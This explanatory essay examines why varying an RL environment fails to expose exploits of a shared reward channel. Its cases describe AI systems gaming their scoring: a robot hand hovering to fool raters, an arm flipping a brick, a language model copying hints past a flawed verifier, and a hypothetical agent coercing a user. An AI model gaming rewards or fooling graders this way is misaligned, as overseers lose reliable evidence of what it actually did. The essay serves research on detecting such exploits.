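# Why varying the environment cannot clear an AI behaviour of exploiting a shared reward channel

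## The invariance test and the parts of a reward channel

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system, or agent, acts in an environment, such as a video game, a physics simulator or a real room, and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, so that the total reward goes up over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a home robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it, but isn't told how to carry it.

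Agents trained like this often find methods that their designers never thought of. Some of these methods are very good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, against the champion Lee Sedol that looked to Go players like an operator's mistake but helped to win the game. Other methods collect the reward without doing the job. An agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It outscored human players by 20 per cent on average without finishing the course.

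When a policy earns a high score in a strange way, its designers have to decide whether the behaviour is a legitimate strategy, which achieves what they intended, or an exploit, which scores well without achieving it. A common way to decide, called the invariance test, is to change the environment, for example by patching the simulator or putting the policy on a real robot. If the behaviour still earns its score, the designers treat it as legitimate. How much the test can reveal depends on what changes when the environment does, which is easier to see by following one score from beginning to end.

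### From an event to a number

A robot hand can learn to grasp an object from people's judgments of its attempts. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), and their system produces a score as follows.

1. Something happens. The fingers close on the object or they don't. In a simulator the physics engine settles this; on a real robot, ordinary physics does.
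2. A camera, real or simulated, turns the event into a clip one to two seconds long.
3. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls a tie, or gives up on comparing them. The contractors took three to five seconds over an average pair, and their instructions for the simulated robots told them to judge only events they had actually witnessed in the clip.
4. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these choices. It gives each moment of a clip a number $\hat r$, which depends on the observation $o_t$ and the action $a_t$ at that moment.
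5. The agent trains to make the sum of those numbers as large as possible.

The link between the choices and the numbers is a formula that also underlies chess ratings. If $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips, the model assumes that a person prefers the first with probability

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

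and training picks the $\hat r$ that best fits the recorded choices.

The reward channel is everything between what happened and the score given for it. Here it consists of the camera, the rater, the rater's instructions and the reward model. Other systems use different parts. A robotics lab may use a success detector, a program that reads the sensors and decides whether the task is done. For a language model learning mathematics, the channel may include a verifier, a program that checks the model's answer and returns the reward.

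When a real hand replaces the simulated one, the physics changes completely, and the camera changes to some degree because real footage replaces rendered images. The raters, their instructions and the reward model need not change, and there is good reason to leave them alone, because if the scoring changed too, nobody could compare scores from before and after the move.

The word "environment" tends to hide whether the scoring changes. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a set of study notes, follows the usual textbook convention that everything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, including the computation of its reward. On this usage, "changing the environment" could mean changing the scoring. People who move a policy from a simulator to a robot use the phrase more narrowly, to mean changing the world while keeping the scoring the same.

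Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, have a notation that keeps these things apart. A transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$; this is how the world works. The true reward $\dot R(s)$ is what the state deserves by the designers' intent. A corruption function $C_s$ then turns true reward into observed reward, the number that the agent gets:

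$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

Where the channel works properly, $C_s$ leaves the reward as it is. Their example of a fault is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1, the maximum. The notation is the same whether a person or a program gives the reward, since either can get it wrong. The invariance test relies on $T$ and $C$ being separate objects, because a designer can then replace $T$ without changing $C$.

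A fault in $C$ also differs from noise. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10 per cent chance that a rater answers at random. This handles slips and lapses of attention, which roughly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but it does little against an illusion that misleads every rater in the same direction. Such an illusion produces false positives, failed or unintended outcomes that the channel scores as successes, reliably enough for an agent to learn from them.

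### What the test catches

The invariance test is useful because nobody needs to suspect a particular fault before running it. It replaces arguments about whether a behaviour looks like cheating with a measurement. In robotics it takes little extra work, because the designers were going to move the policy to a real machine anyway.

The invariance test is very well suited to environment exploits, which are behaviours that score well because of a fault in one environment. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The trick depended on a bug in the simulator's physics, so it should stop working once somebody fixes the bug or builds the robot.

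For the walker that is only a prediction, but *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on a similar trick. Agents learned to navigate to a given point in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. When an agent bumped into a wall, Habitat let it slide along the wall instead of stopping, and agents learned to use this to cut corners through space that no robot could cross. The team then tested nine agents in a real room and in a 3D-scanned copy of it, 810 runs in all. With sliding on, nearly every agent succeeded almost every time in the simulator, while success on the real robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18 with sliding on and 0.844 with it off.

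Switching off sliding is itself an invariance test of the patching kind. The team ran it in a larger set of scanned homes and offices, scoring the agents on success weighted by path length, which favours short routes. The three agents trained with sliding lost 42 to 47 per cent of their score when the team turned it off, while the six trained without it lost 13 to 38 per cent. Kadian and colleagues write that sliding policies "fail disastrously" in the real world, where the robot's bump sensors stop it on contact, but in their own test room, furnished with cardboard boxes, the three did about as well as the other six. According to *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025), it is now common practice to switch sliding off, and only one of the code repositories surveyed there still left it on.

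An agent succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal. The team kept this rule and the rest of the task definition unchanged when they moved from simulator to robot, a switch that took one line of code. The simulator provides the agent's position directly, but the robot needed a sensor, so the team mounted a laser scanner on it and checked the scanner by hand with a measuring tape in 45 tests. It was off by about 7 centimetres on average, which is accurate enough for a 20-centimetre rule. The team therefore checked the one part of the reward channel that they had to replace, but not the rule they carried over. They had no particular reason to doubt that rule, and it looks sound for this task, but a flawed rule would be a problem because it would carry over in the same way.

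### Two exploits that would survive the move

The robot hand from the worked example went wrong in this way. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same research, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp items. The robot instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The raters, who saw one flat view with few clues to depth, approved the behaviour.

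This trick does not depend on a bug in the physics. A real hand can hover in front of a real camera just as well, and a better physics engine would only make the hovering more realistic. The trick worked because of what the raters could not see. They knew what a grasp was, and would presumably have marked the behaviour down had they seen it from the side. Real footage has shadows and textures that a plain simulation lacks, and these might have revealed the trick. But then the better picture would have exposed it, and the picture is part of the reward channel. A team that moved to a real robot and filmed it from the same angle in poor light would have learned nothing from the move.

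To fix the problem, OpenAI's researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the raters estimate depth. This changed what the raters could see and left the hand's mechanics alone. The same step can also serve as a test, called a channel perturbation, in which the reward channel is deliberately changed to see whether a behaviour keeps its score.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) tried to train a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Rewarding only the finished stack taught the arm nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. So they added smaller rewards for the earlier steps, giving 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for the stack. The program counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, because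 they wrote that this "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

That was true of the brick as a whole. But the program measured the height at the wrong point, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as the bottom face. Flipping the brick over raises that face, so the arm learned to collect the grasping reward that way, which is much easier than picking the brick up.

The simulator reported the brick's position correctly and the program applied its rule correctly, but the rule was wrong, and it would be just as wrong on a real table. Popov and colleagues had modelled their simulation closely on a real arm in their lab, and in early trials performance and learning speed generally matched between the two, so the real arm could very likely flip a real brick. A physical set-up would need a new sensor to locate the bricks. If that sensor's readings went into the old formula, the flip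 would still receive a reward of 0.25.

The hovering hand and the flipped brick are both channel exploits: behaviours that score well because the reward channel misjudges them, in every environment that uses the channel. The channel goes wrong at a different point in each case, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) has useful terms for the difference. It divides what it calls the reward process into the reward function, the mechanism that collects sensory data for it, and sometimes a way for the user to update the function. A perfect function can receive false input, as when the paper's imaginary self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination and stops driving. A function can also receive accurate input but reward the wrong thing, such as the height of the brick's bottom face. These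 faults need different remedies. A second camera would have exposed the hand, but stopping the flipping required a corrected formula, which would not have helped a rater who couldn't judge depth.

### Why the line is hard to draw

Designers may not be able to recognise a channel exploit on sight. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped brick at the undesirable end and Move 37 at the other, and write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". A solution's place on the spectrum depends on whether the task specification was correct, and a designer who could be sure of that would not need to ask whether the solution was an exploit. The invariance test is appealing because it seems to offer an objective criterion.

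Dharna and colleagues sort their cases into two groups. In one, the reward itself is flawed, and the fix is usually to change what the agent is rewarded for. In the other, the environment has glitches or gaps, and the fix is to repair those. They put the hovering hand in the first group. They also call the boundary between the groups "necessarily fuzzy", since rewards and environments specify a task together. In one case, the label depends on which fix the researchers chose. Agents learning to fight small battles in the game StarCraft II left the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over their army and fought well, which raised the rewards. Dharna and colleagues class this as an environmental weakness because the fix changed the logic at the edge of the area. If the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving instead, it would have counted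 as a flawed reward.

Even the wall-sliding exploit in Habitat needed both odd physics and careless measurement. The simulator measured the length of each step as a straight line from the old position to the new one, even where that line ran through a wall. This did no harm once the sliding was removed, so changing the physics happened to be enough to stop the exploit.

A fault can also start on real hardware. The survey describes a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in which an evolutionary algorithm configured a real circuit board and was scored on producing a steady oscillation. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its output fluctuated rapidly. The circuit had become a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers, and these were steady enough over the two milliseconds that the scoring program sampled. Moving the board to a room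 without computers would presumably have stopped this from working, and so would a longer sample. But the experiment already ran on real hardware, so the advice to "try it in the real world" would not have helped, and it took a second instrument to show what the circuit was doing.

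## Why a shared flaw leaves the test with nothing to measure

Designers who run the invariance test on a puzzling high score are trying to tell whether it came from a legitimate strategy, an environment exploit or a channel exploit. A test result helps them choose between two of these explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one explanation divided by its probability under the other, measures how much the result helps. A ratio of 1 gives them no reason to favour either explanation.

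### Three explanations and one result

Suppose that before the test the designers assign a probability of 0.6 to a legitimate strategy, 0.3 to an environment exploit and 0.1 to a channel exploit. (All the numbers here are invented.) A legitimate strategy has a 0.9 chance of keeping its score when the environment changes, because good policies sometimes fail on a new robot. An environment exploit has only a 0.05 chance. A channel exploit also has a 0.9 chance, because the new environment uses the same flawed scoring. To apply Bayes' rule, the designers multiply each starting probability by the corresponding chance of keeping the score, then rescale the products so that they add up to 1.

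| Explanation | Before the test | Chance of surviving | Product | After surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate strategy | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.540 | 0.84 |
| Environment exploit | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| Channel exploit | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.14 |

The test was worth running because it cut the probability of some kind of exploit from 40 per cent to 16 per cent. The whole fall came from the environment exploit, which became 18 times less likely relative to a legitimate strategy once the behaviour survived the test. But the odds of a legitimate strategy to a channel exploit stayed at 6 to 1. Channel exploits rose from a quarter of the exploit probability to 86 per cent of it, so designers who still have doubts should look at the scoring.

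Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help much. If the behaviour also survives a second, unrelated change of environment, the probability of a legitimate strategy rises from 0.837 to 0.856. However many changes it survives, that probability can't exceed six sevenths, or about 0.857, because the tests don't change the 6 to 1 odds of a legitimate strategy over one that exploits the shared flaw.

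Giving both explanations the same 0.9 chance of surviving the move may even overstate the test's value. A robot hand that really grasps has to cope with friction and slippery objects, while one that only hovers in front of the camera has much less to get right. If real grasping had a 0.6 chance of surviving and hovering kept its 0.9, survival would be slight evidence for the exploit, lowering the odds in favour of real grasping from 6:1 to 4:1.

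### The No Free Lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues reach a related conclusion without assigning any probabilities. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, which consists of a set of states $\mathcal S$, a set of actions $\mathcal A$, a set of possible rewards $\mathcal R$, a transition function and a reward function. Their corrupt reward MDP adds the corruption function $C$:

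$$\mu = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{R}, T, \dot R, C \rangle$$

The agent sees only the observed reward and doesn't know which problem in a class $\mathcal M$ it faces. A policy's regret is how much less true reward it earns over $t$ steps than the best policy for the actual problem.

The No Free Lunch theorem covers the case in which the designers rule nothing out. Rewards are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Then every policy $\pi$, from any starting state $s_0$, satisfies

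$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M, \pi, s_0, t) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_{\check\pi} \mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M, \check\pi, s_0, t)$$

In other words, the worst-case regret of the cleverest policy is at least half that of the most foolish one.

The proof gives every possible world a twin. Take any true reward function and corruption function, reverse the first, and adjust the second to match:

$$\dot R^-(s) = 1 - \dot R(s), \qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1 - x)$$

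The reversals cancel when the twin's reward passes through the twin's channel:

$$C^-_s(\dot R^-(s)) = C_s\big(1 - (1 - \dot R(s))\big) = C_s(\dot R(s)) = \hat R(s)$$

So in every state, the observed reward is the same in both worlds. An agent has the same experiences in each and so behaves the same way, but if it earns a true total of $G$ in the original world, it earns $t - G$ in the twin.

Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest true totals that any policy could earn in the original world. The agent's regret there is $M - G$. In the twin, the best possible total is $t - m$, so the agent's regret is $(t - m) - (t - G) = G - m$. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, so at least one of them is $(M - m)/2$ or more. Since $M - m$ is also the regret of the worst policy in the original world, choosing the world where this gap is largest gives the theorem.

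Everitt and colleagues illustrate the result with their house robot, which could bake cakes instead of standing in the shower. With some simple numbers added, the two worlds look like this:

| Behaviour | Observed reward in both worlds | True reward, original world | True reward, twin world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking cakes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sensor is wrong about the shower in the original world, while in the twin it is right about the shower and wrong about the cakes. The robot cannot tell from its experience which world it lives in.

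The paper doesn't discuss the invariance test, but its argument easily extends to that test. The twins share a transition function $T$, and the proof holds for any $T$. Changing $T$ makes some states easier to reach and others harder, but each state still has the same observed reward in both worlds. A test that changes only $T$ therefore can't distinguish the twins.

### Less extreme versions of the result

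The twin is implausible, because the designer would have to have wanted the robot to stand in the shower all along. Everitt and colleagues call the theorem unsurprising, since allowing every corruption function cuts any connection between observed and true reward. They therefore also analysed a restricted case, in which some states are known to be safe, such as those where the robot is back in the lab, and only a limited number of the others are corrupt. In this case, the agent also can't get trapped, it can stay in any state, and states with high true reward are common.

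Even so, they construct problems in which an agent's average regret per step approaches $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states not known to be safe. With 100 such states that is 0.99, when the maximum reward is 1. This holds both for an agent that maximises observed reward and for one that treats observed reward as evidence about true reward. The second case is more worrying, because designers who study a score are also using it as evidence. Two corrupt states are enough. The agent settles on one that has the lowest true reward, while the other has the highest true reward but the lowest observed reward.

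In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) get a similar result from a much more ordinary fault. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a language model on the scores that a verifier gives its answers. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and may also accept some wrong ones. The verifier gives the same labels in a world where all the accepted answers are correct as in one where some are wrong, so the training record has the same distribution in both, even if it includes every prompt, answer, label and gradient. An alarm that relies on this record will therefore go off just as often when nothing is wrong as when something is. Even designers who know that errors exist can't use the record to work out which accepted answers are wrong.

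This version has no reversed world. The two worlds differ only in whether some accepted answers should have been accepted, which is what designers want to know when they suspect a channel exploit. More data from the same verifier can't settle that question, and neither can data on new problems.

An experiment in the same paper gives an idea of how large the gap can get. A small language model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. An answer was correct only if every digit was right, but the verifier checked just the last two. Each prompt also included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits, so copying the hint was enough to earn the reward. The team first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent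 of its answers on test prompts, and 2.2 per cent were correct. Anyone who tried the model on those prompts and looked only at the verifier's score would have cleared it. (A set of prompts without the hint might have caused it trouble, since the hint belongs to the prompts and not to the verifier.)

### Why an inflated score goes unchallenged

Everitt and colleagues trace the difficulty to what they call self-observing states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If being in that state also makes the sensor fail, every reading of the state is faulty.

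In their example, each of two states has a true reward of either 0 or 1. The agent sees a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, and it knows that at most one of the states is corrupt. Both observed rewards may be correct. If the second state is corrupt, both true rewards are 0, and if the first is corrupt, both are 1. The agent can rule out only a true reward of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, because both states would have to be corrupt. It can return to the second state a thousand times and see 1 every time without learning whether that is the true reward.

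The invariance test collects more readings of this kind. If designers move the robot to a second house and it stands in the shower there, the new score comes from the same sensor, which is wet again. A reading of the shower from somewhere else would help, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen about it. The paper calls this decoupled feedback.

### Variety during training

Designers can also vary the environment while the agent is learning, hoping that it will not learn exploits that work in only a few places. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested how this affects shared and unshared faults. They trained a very small language model on 64 multiplication problems, using a verifier that accepted the right product and one wrong answer for each problem. They kept the number of verifier mistakes constant and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from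 one to all 64.

Before reinforcement learning, about 13 per cent of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. Training cut this to 2.5 per cent when each problem accepted a different wrong answer. When all 64 problems accepted the same one, the share ended at 16 per cent on average, although the ten runs ranged from 2 to 56 per cent and half of them finished below the starting level. The pattern was much clearer with a learning rate three times as high. The share of wrong answers then rose by 60 percentage points when all the problems accepted the same one, and fell by about 10 when each accepted a different one.

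This happens because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Training on a problem that rejects a wrong answer makes the model less likely to give that answer on any problem, and training on one that accepts it makes the model more likely to. The other 63 problems therefore discourage a wrong answer that works on only one, but no problem discourages a wrong answer that works on all of them. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, so that the problems could not influence one another, the effect of sharing disappeared.

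They also compared two repairs to the verifier that removed equal numbers of errors. One removed a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers scattered across the problems. The first left the model 8 percentage points more accurate at the lower learning rate and 38 points more accurate at the higher one. So it matters a good deal whether an error is shared, and counting the verifier's errors would not have shown this.

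The experiment used a model with about 100,000 parameters, and the researchers planted the wrong answers and taught the model to give them. At the highest learning rates, even the unshared wrong answers spread. Still, the results fit the three-explanation calculation well. Variety works against exploits that depend on a particular problem, but it does little or nothing against one that works on every problem.

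*Physics of RL*, a forum post built around a mathematical toy model, compares task-specific skills with reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader rewards and acts on that, whether or not anyone intended it. In the toy model, adding more varied training environments makes reward-seeking more likely to win, assuming that it gives an advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as the task-specific skills do. The post describes these assumptions as possibly unrealistic and reports only simulations. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has since introduced a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training. The toy model lacks such measurements.

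A reader's comment under the post points out that arithmetic works in a great many environments, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. This matters for the invariance test too, because a good skill and a channel exploit can both be very general. A designer who finds that a behaviour works everywhere still doesn't know which of the two it is.

### Two meanings of "it transfers"

When a team reports that a behaviour transferred to the real world, they may mean that its score persisted or that they saw the robot do what they wanted. The 6 to 1 odds apply to the first kind of report.

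The second kind is much better evidence because the observer sees the hand from another angle, not because the environment has changed. Someone standing next to a real robot hand would notice that its fingers were empty, but so would someone who rotated the view in the simulator. If such a look confirms a real grasp 95 per cent of the time and mistakes hovering for a grasp 5 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 19. The odds of a real grasp then rise from 6 to 1 to 114 to 1, whether the hand is real or simulated.

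Real-world testing probably has such a good reputation partly because robots usually have people around them who see things the reward channel doesn't record. When a language model is tested on new prompts, nobody sees those things unless someone reads the answers.

Moya and colleagues show how much such reading can help. They repeated the digit experiment with the same task and flawed verifier but added audits, meaning that the training also received the true verdict on some of the accepted answers and used it to push the model away from errors. With audits of all the accepted answers, 97.2 per cent of the model's answers on the test prompts were correct. With audits of a random quarter, 95.2 per cent were correct, compared with 2.2 per cent without audits. The audits supplied information about correctness that had not passed through the verifier. Their impossibility result applies only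 to a record with no such information, so audits avoid it.

An independent look can itself go wrong. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents, avoids relying on human experts or language models to spot exploits because these judges "may themselves fail". Instead, it plants known exploits in the tasks and passes every action the agent takes through a layer of software that can flag any use of them exactly. This gives a reliable count for the planted exploits, but somebody still has to look at the outcome to catch exploits that the designers didn't think of.

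### When changing the environment does help

The argument assumes that the flaw works in the same way after the change. Everitt and colleagues make the corruption function in their model stationary, so the same state always gets the same distortion, and they list other kinds of corruption as an open question. In practice, changing the environment often disturbs the channel a little. The team may have to mount the camera somewhere else in a new room, and even rearranging the objects in front of a robot can affect an exploit.

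Suppose moving the camera halves the channel exploit's chance of survival, from 0.9 to 0.45. If the behaviour survives, the odds favouring a legitimate strategy over a channel exploit double from 6:1 to 12:1, and the probability of a legitimate strategy rises to 0.90, above the previous ceiling. This is real evidence, but the designers get it by luck. They don't know what the flaw is, so they can't tell whether moving the camera affected it, or whether to use 0.45 or 0.9.

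A drop in the score would also be easy to misread. With the same figures, a behaviour that fails the test has a 71 per cent chance of being an environment exploit and a 14 per cent chance of being a channel exploit. The designers would reasonably patch the simulator, but if the behaviour was a channel exploit, the fault in the channel would remain for the next policy to exploit.

Some faults also need a local trigger. The shower robot's sensor is defective wherever the robot goes, but in a house without a shower it may never get wet. The score would then fall, and the invariance test would catch the fault even though it lies in the channel. The test misses such a fault only when the trigger is also present in every environment, as when a camera always films from the same side or a formula always measures the wrong face of a brick.

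The theorem covers the worst case, for someone who knows nothing about the channel, so it doesn't show that channel exploits are common. Designers usually know something about the channel. In Go, the rules decide who won, and AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win under those rules, so there is very little room for the score to be wrong. The starting probability of 0.1 in the example has to come from such knowledge. Everitt and colleagues considered simply assuming that the observed reward is always close to the true reward, but rejected this because it fails in all their examples, where the corrupt states have high observed reward and little or no true reward.

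### Whether anything that works in the real world is a real solution

Someone might object that this is too suspicious. If a behaviour works on a real robot in a real room, they might say, calling it an exploit only means that it surprised the designers.

The objection is right for some tasks. If the aim is to get a robot within 20 centimetres of a point, and a tape measure shows that it is, the robot has succeeded. The objection seems persuasive because of cases like this one, where the score measures what the designers wanted and somebody has checked the measurement.

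Everitt and colleagues note that the true reward in the boat-racing game CoastRunners could be the boat's final position or its finishing time, "depending on the designers' intentions". The designers could also have wanted only points, and then circling in the lagoon would be a very good strategy. The boat, the water and the score are the same in each case. Whether the circling is an exploit depends on what the designers wanted, and trying the boat on more tracks can't reveal that.

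Another comment under *Physics of RL* describes a case where everything the score measures is real. Someone who wants to be healthier sets up a powerful agent and rewards it according to their heart rate, hours of sleep and daily steps. The agent might suggest exercise routines and encourage the user, as the user intended. Or it might force the user to do cardio forever, under threat of death. In the second case, the user really takes the steps and they are counted correctly, and the agent could get the same numbers from the next user by the same method.

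## What a change to the reward channel must do to be informative

Changing the environment does not help distinguish a legitimate strategy from a channel exploit, because both tend to keep their score. A channel perturbation changes how behaviour is scored. It can help distinguish the two if legitimate behaviour would keep its score under the change and the suspected exploit would lose it.

Designers can often run such a test without letting the policy act again. They score a recording of its earlier behaviour through the altered channel, so any difference from the original score must come from the channel. Retraining the policy under the altered channel instead may repair the fault, but it also gives the policy a chance to find a new one, so the next high score will be as hard to interpret as the first.

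### The requirements in numbers

Suppose the odds are 6 to 1 in favour of a real grasp over a hovering hand, and the designers then view the hand through a second camera to one side. A real grasp has a 0.9 chance of keeping its score from that angle, and a hovering hand has a 0.2 chance. If the hand keeps its score, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and the odds rise to 27 to 1. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.1/0.8, and the odds fall to 3 to 4, which makes hovering the more likely explanation.

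A camera right beside the original one would be much less use, because hovering would look almost as convincing from there. A badly lit camera at the side has the opposite problem, since real grasps would often fail too. With some invented figures for both, the three cameras compare like this:

| Second camera | Real grasp keeps its score | Hovering keeps its score | Odds if the score survives | Odds if it doesn't |
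|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view from the side | 0.9 | 0.2 | 27 to 1 | 3 to 4 |
| Clear view from beside the first camera | 0.9 | 0.7 | 7.7 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Dark view from the side | 0.5 | 0.1 | 30 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |

A pass in the dark view is good evidence, but half of all real grasps fail there, so a failure says little.

The designers can estimate these chances by staging twenty real grasps and twenty hovers, scoring them through the second camera and counting how many pass. But the only exploit these counts cover is hovering. A hand that cheats in some other way may pass the second camera as easily as a real grasp does, so a pass is evidence only against exploits that the new camera would have disrupted.

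### Five things to change

Channel perturbations differ in which part of the scoring they alter, and this largely determines which flaws they can expose.

| What changes | Example | What it could expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input to the sensor | A new camera angle, re-rendered frames, renamed objects in a test problem | An exploit that depends on how things look to the sensor | A wrong rule applied to an accurate input |
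| The rule that turns input into a score | Measuring a brick at a different point | A formula that rewards the wrong thing | False input that satisfies both rules |
| The identity of the grader | Another person or another language model | One grader's peculiar mistakes | Mistakes that both graders make |
| The grader's knowledge or time | A reference answer, a longer look | Errors caused by ignorance or haste | Instructions that ask for the wrong thing |
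| The policy's beliefs about the grader | Telling a model that the grader rewards something else | Reward-seeking | An exploit learned as a habit, without any idea of a grader |

Detecting the hovering hand requires a change from the first row of this table, and detecting the flipped Lego brick requires one from the second, a change of rule. The new rule has to fail in different cases from the old one, but it doesn't have to be better, so a designer can write it without knowing the right rule. For example, a rule that gives reward when the brick no longer touches the table is easy to cheat by tossing the brick in the air. It would still expose the flip, since a flipped brick lies on the table upside down.

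Extra time or knowledge can help a hurried grader. Some of the raters in the hand experiment might have noticed the gap between the fingers and the object if they had been given a depth reading, or a minute for each pair of clips instead of a few seconds.

Changing the policy's beliefs differs from the other changes because it leaves the reward channel alone. The policy has to act again, and the designers look for a change in its behaviour instead of its score. This works only for a policy that has beliefs about graders, so it could not have been used on the arm that flipped the brick.

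### Decoupled feedback

Decoupled feedback judges one state from another, as when someone in the kitchen reports on the shower. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, an agent in state $s$ receives a reading of the reward in some randomly chosen state $s'$. They write this reading as $\hat R_s(s')$, where $s$ is the state in which the judgement is made and $s'$ is the state being judged. If nobody can judge $s'$ from $s$, the reading is blank, written #.

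Their two-state example, with readings of 0 and 1 and at most one corrupt state, shows how much this helps. Each pair in the table lists the first state's reward, then the second's.

| Type of feedback | Readings taken in state 1 | Readings taken in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, #) | (#, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

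With decoupled feedback, both states give the same complete pair of readings, (0, 1). If the true rewards were anything else, both states would have to be corrupt, and the agent knows that at most one is.

The general theorem assumes that at most $q$ states are corrupt and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent can then learn every true reward in a finite expected time if, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

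- it can judge the state from somewhere known to be safe, or
- it can judge the state from more than $2q$ different states.

A reading from a safe state is correct by definition. Without one, the agent takes a majority vote. If two states may be corrupt, it needs readings from five states, because at most two can be wrong and the other three will agree, whereas four readings could end in a tie. This is a large improvement on ordinary feedback, where two corrupt states were enough to make an agent lose nearly all of its reward.

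The guarantee on learning time is very weak, because the agent in the proof finds its readings by wandering at random. Designers testing a behaviour can choose where to judge it from, so they could bring a recording from the shower back to the lab for somebody to assess carefully, which meets the first condition. Everitt and colleagues expect agents that draw on several sources of evidence to be the safest. They are less confident about learning from a person's actions alone, since actions in one place mostly reveal the value of places nearby.

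### When the error follows the thing judged

The theorem assumes that corruption depends on the state in which a judgement is made. Any reading taken in a corrupt state may be wrong, but readings taken in a sound state are correct, whatever they are about. This assumption fits a sensor that fails when it gets wet in the shower but works in the kitchen. Everitt and colleagues say that modelling a human supervisor's misjudgements probably requires different assumptions.

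The hovering hand shows why, because the error comes from the clip itself. If a rater approves the clip in one room, moving them to another room won't help, and neither will using a hundred raters in a hundred rooms. In the notation, $\hat R_s(\text{hovering})$ is 1 for every $s$, although the true reward is 0. Every place from which anyone judges the clip then counts as corrupt, so no place is safe, and the number of votes can never exceed twice the number of corrupt votes.

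The two-state example becomes misleading in this case. Suppose the second state is a hovering hand that fools everybody. The readings are again (0, 1) from both states, and the agent concludes with certainty that hovering deserves a reward of 1. The agreement that settled the question before is now worthless, and the agent can't tell this from the readings. This is why the No Free Lunch theorem also applies to decoupled feedback. Without further assumptions, an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every reading is corrupt in a consistent way.

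So a second judgement has to differ from the first in whatever caused the mistake. For the shower, the cause is the sensor's location, and for the hand, it is the picture. Designers who don't know the cause have to guess, and they often guess that it lies in the grader.

### How often graders make the same mistake

Each added grader gives another position from which to judge a behaviour. If at most $q$ graders are wrong about the behaviour, a panel of more than $2q$ will judge it correctly by majority. But several studies have found that language models' mistakes overlap to a large extent.

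In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company overlapped more, but a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for which company made the models.

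In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

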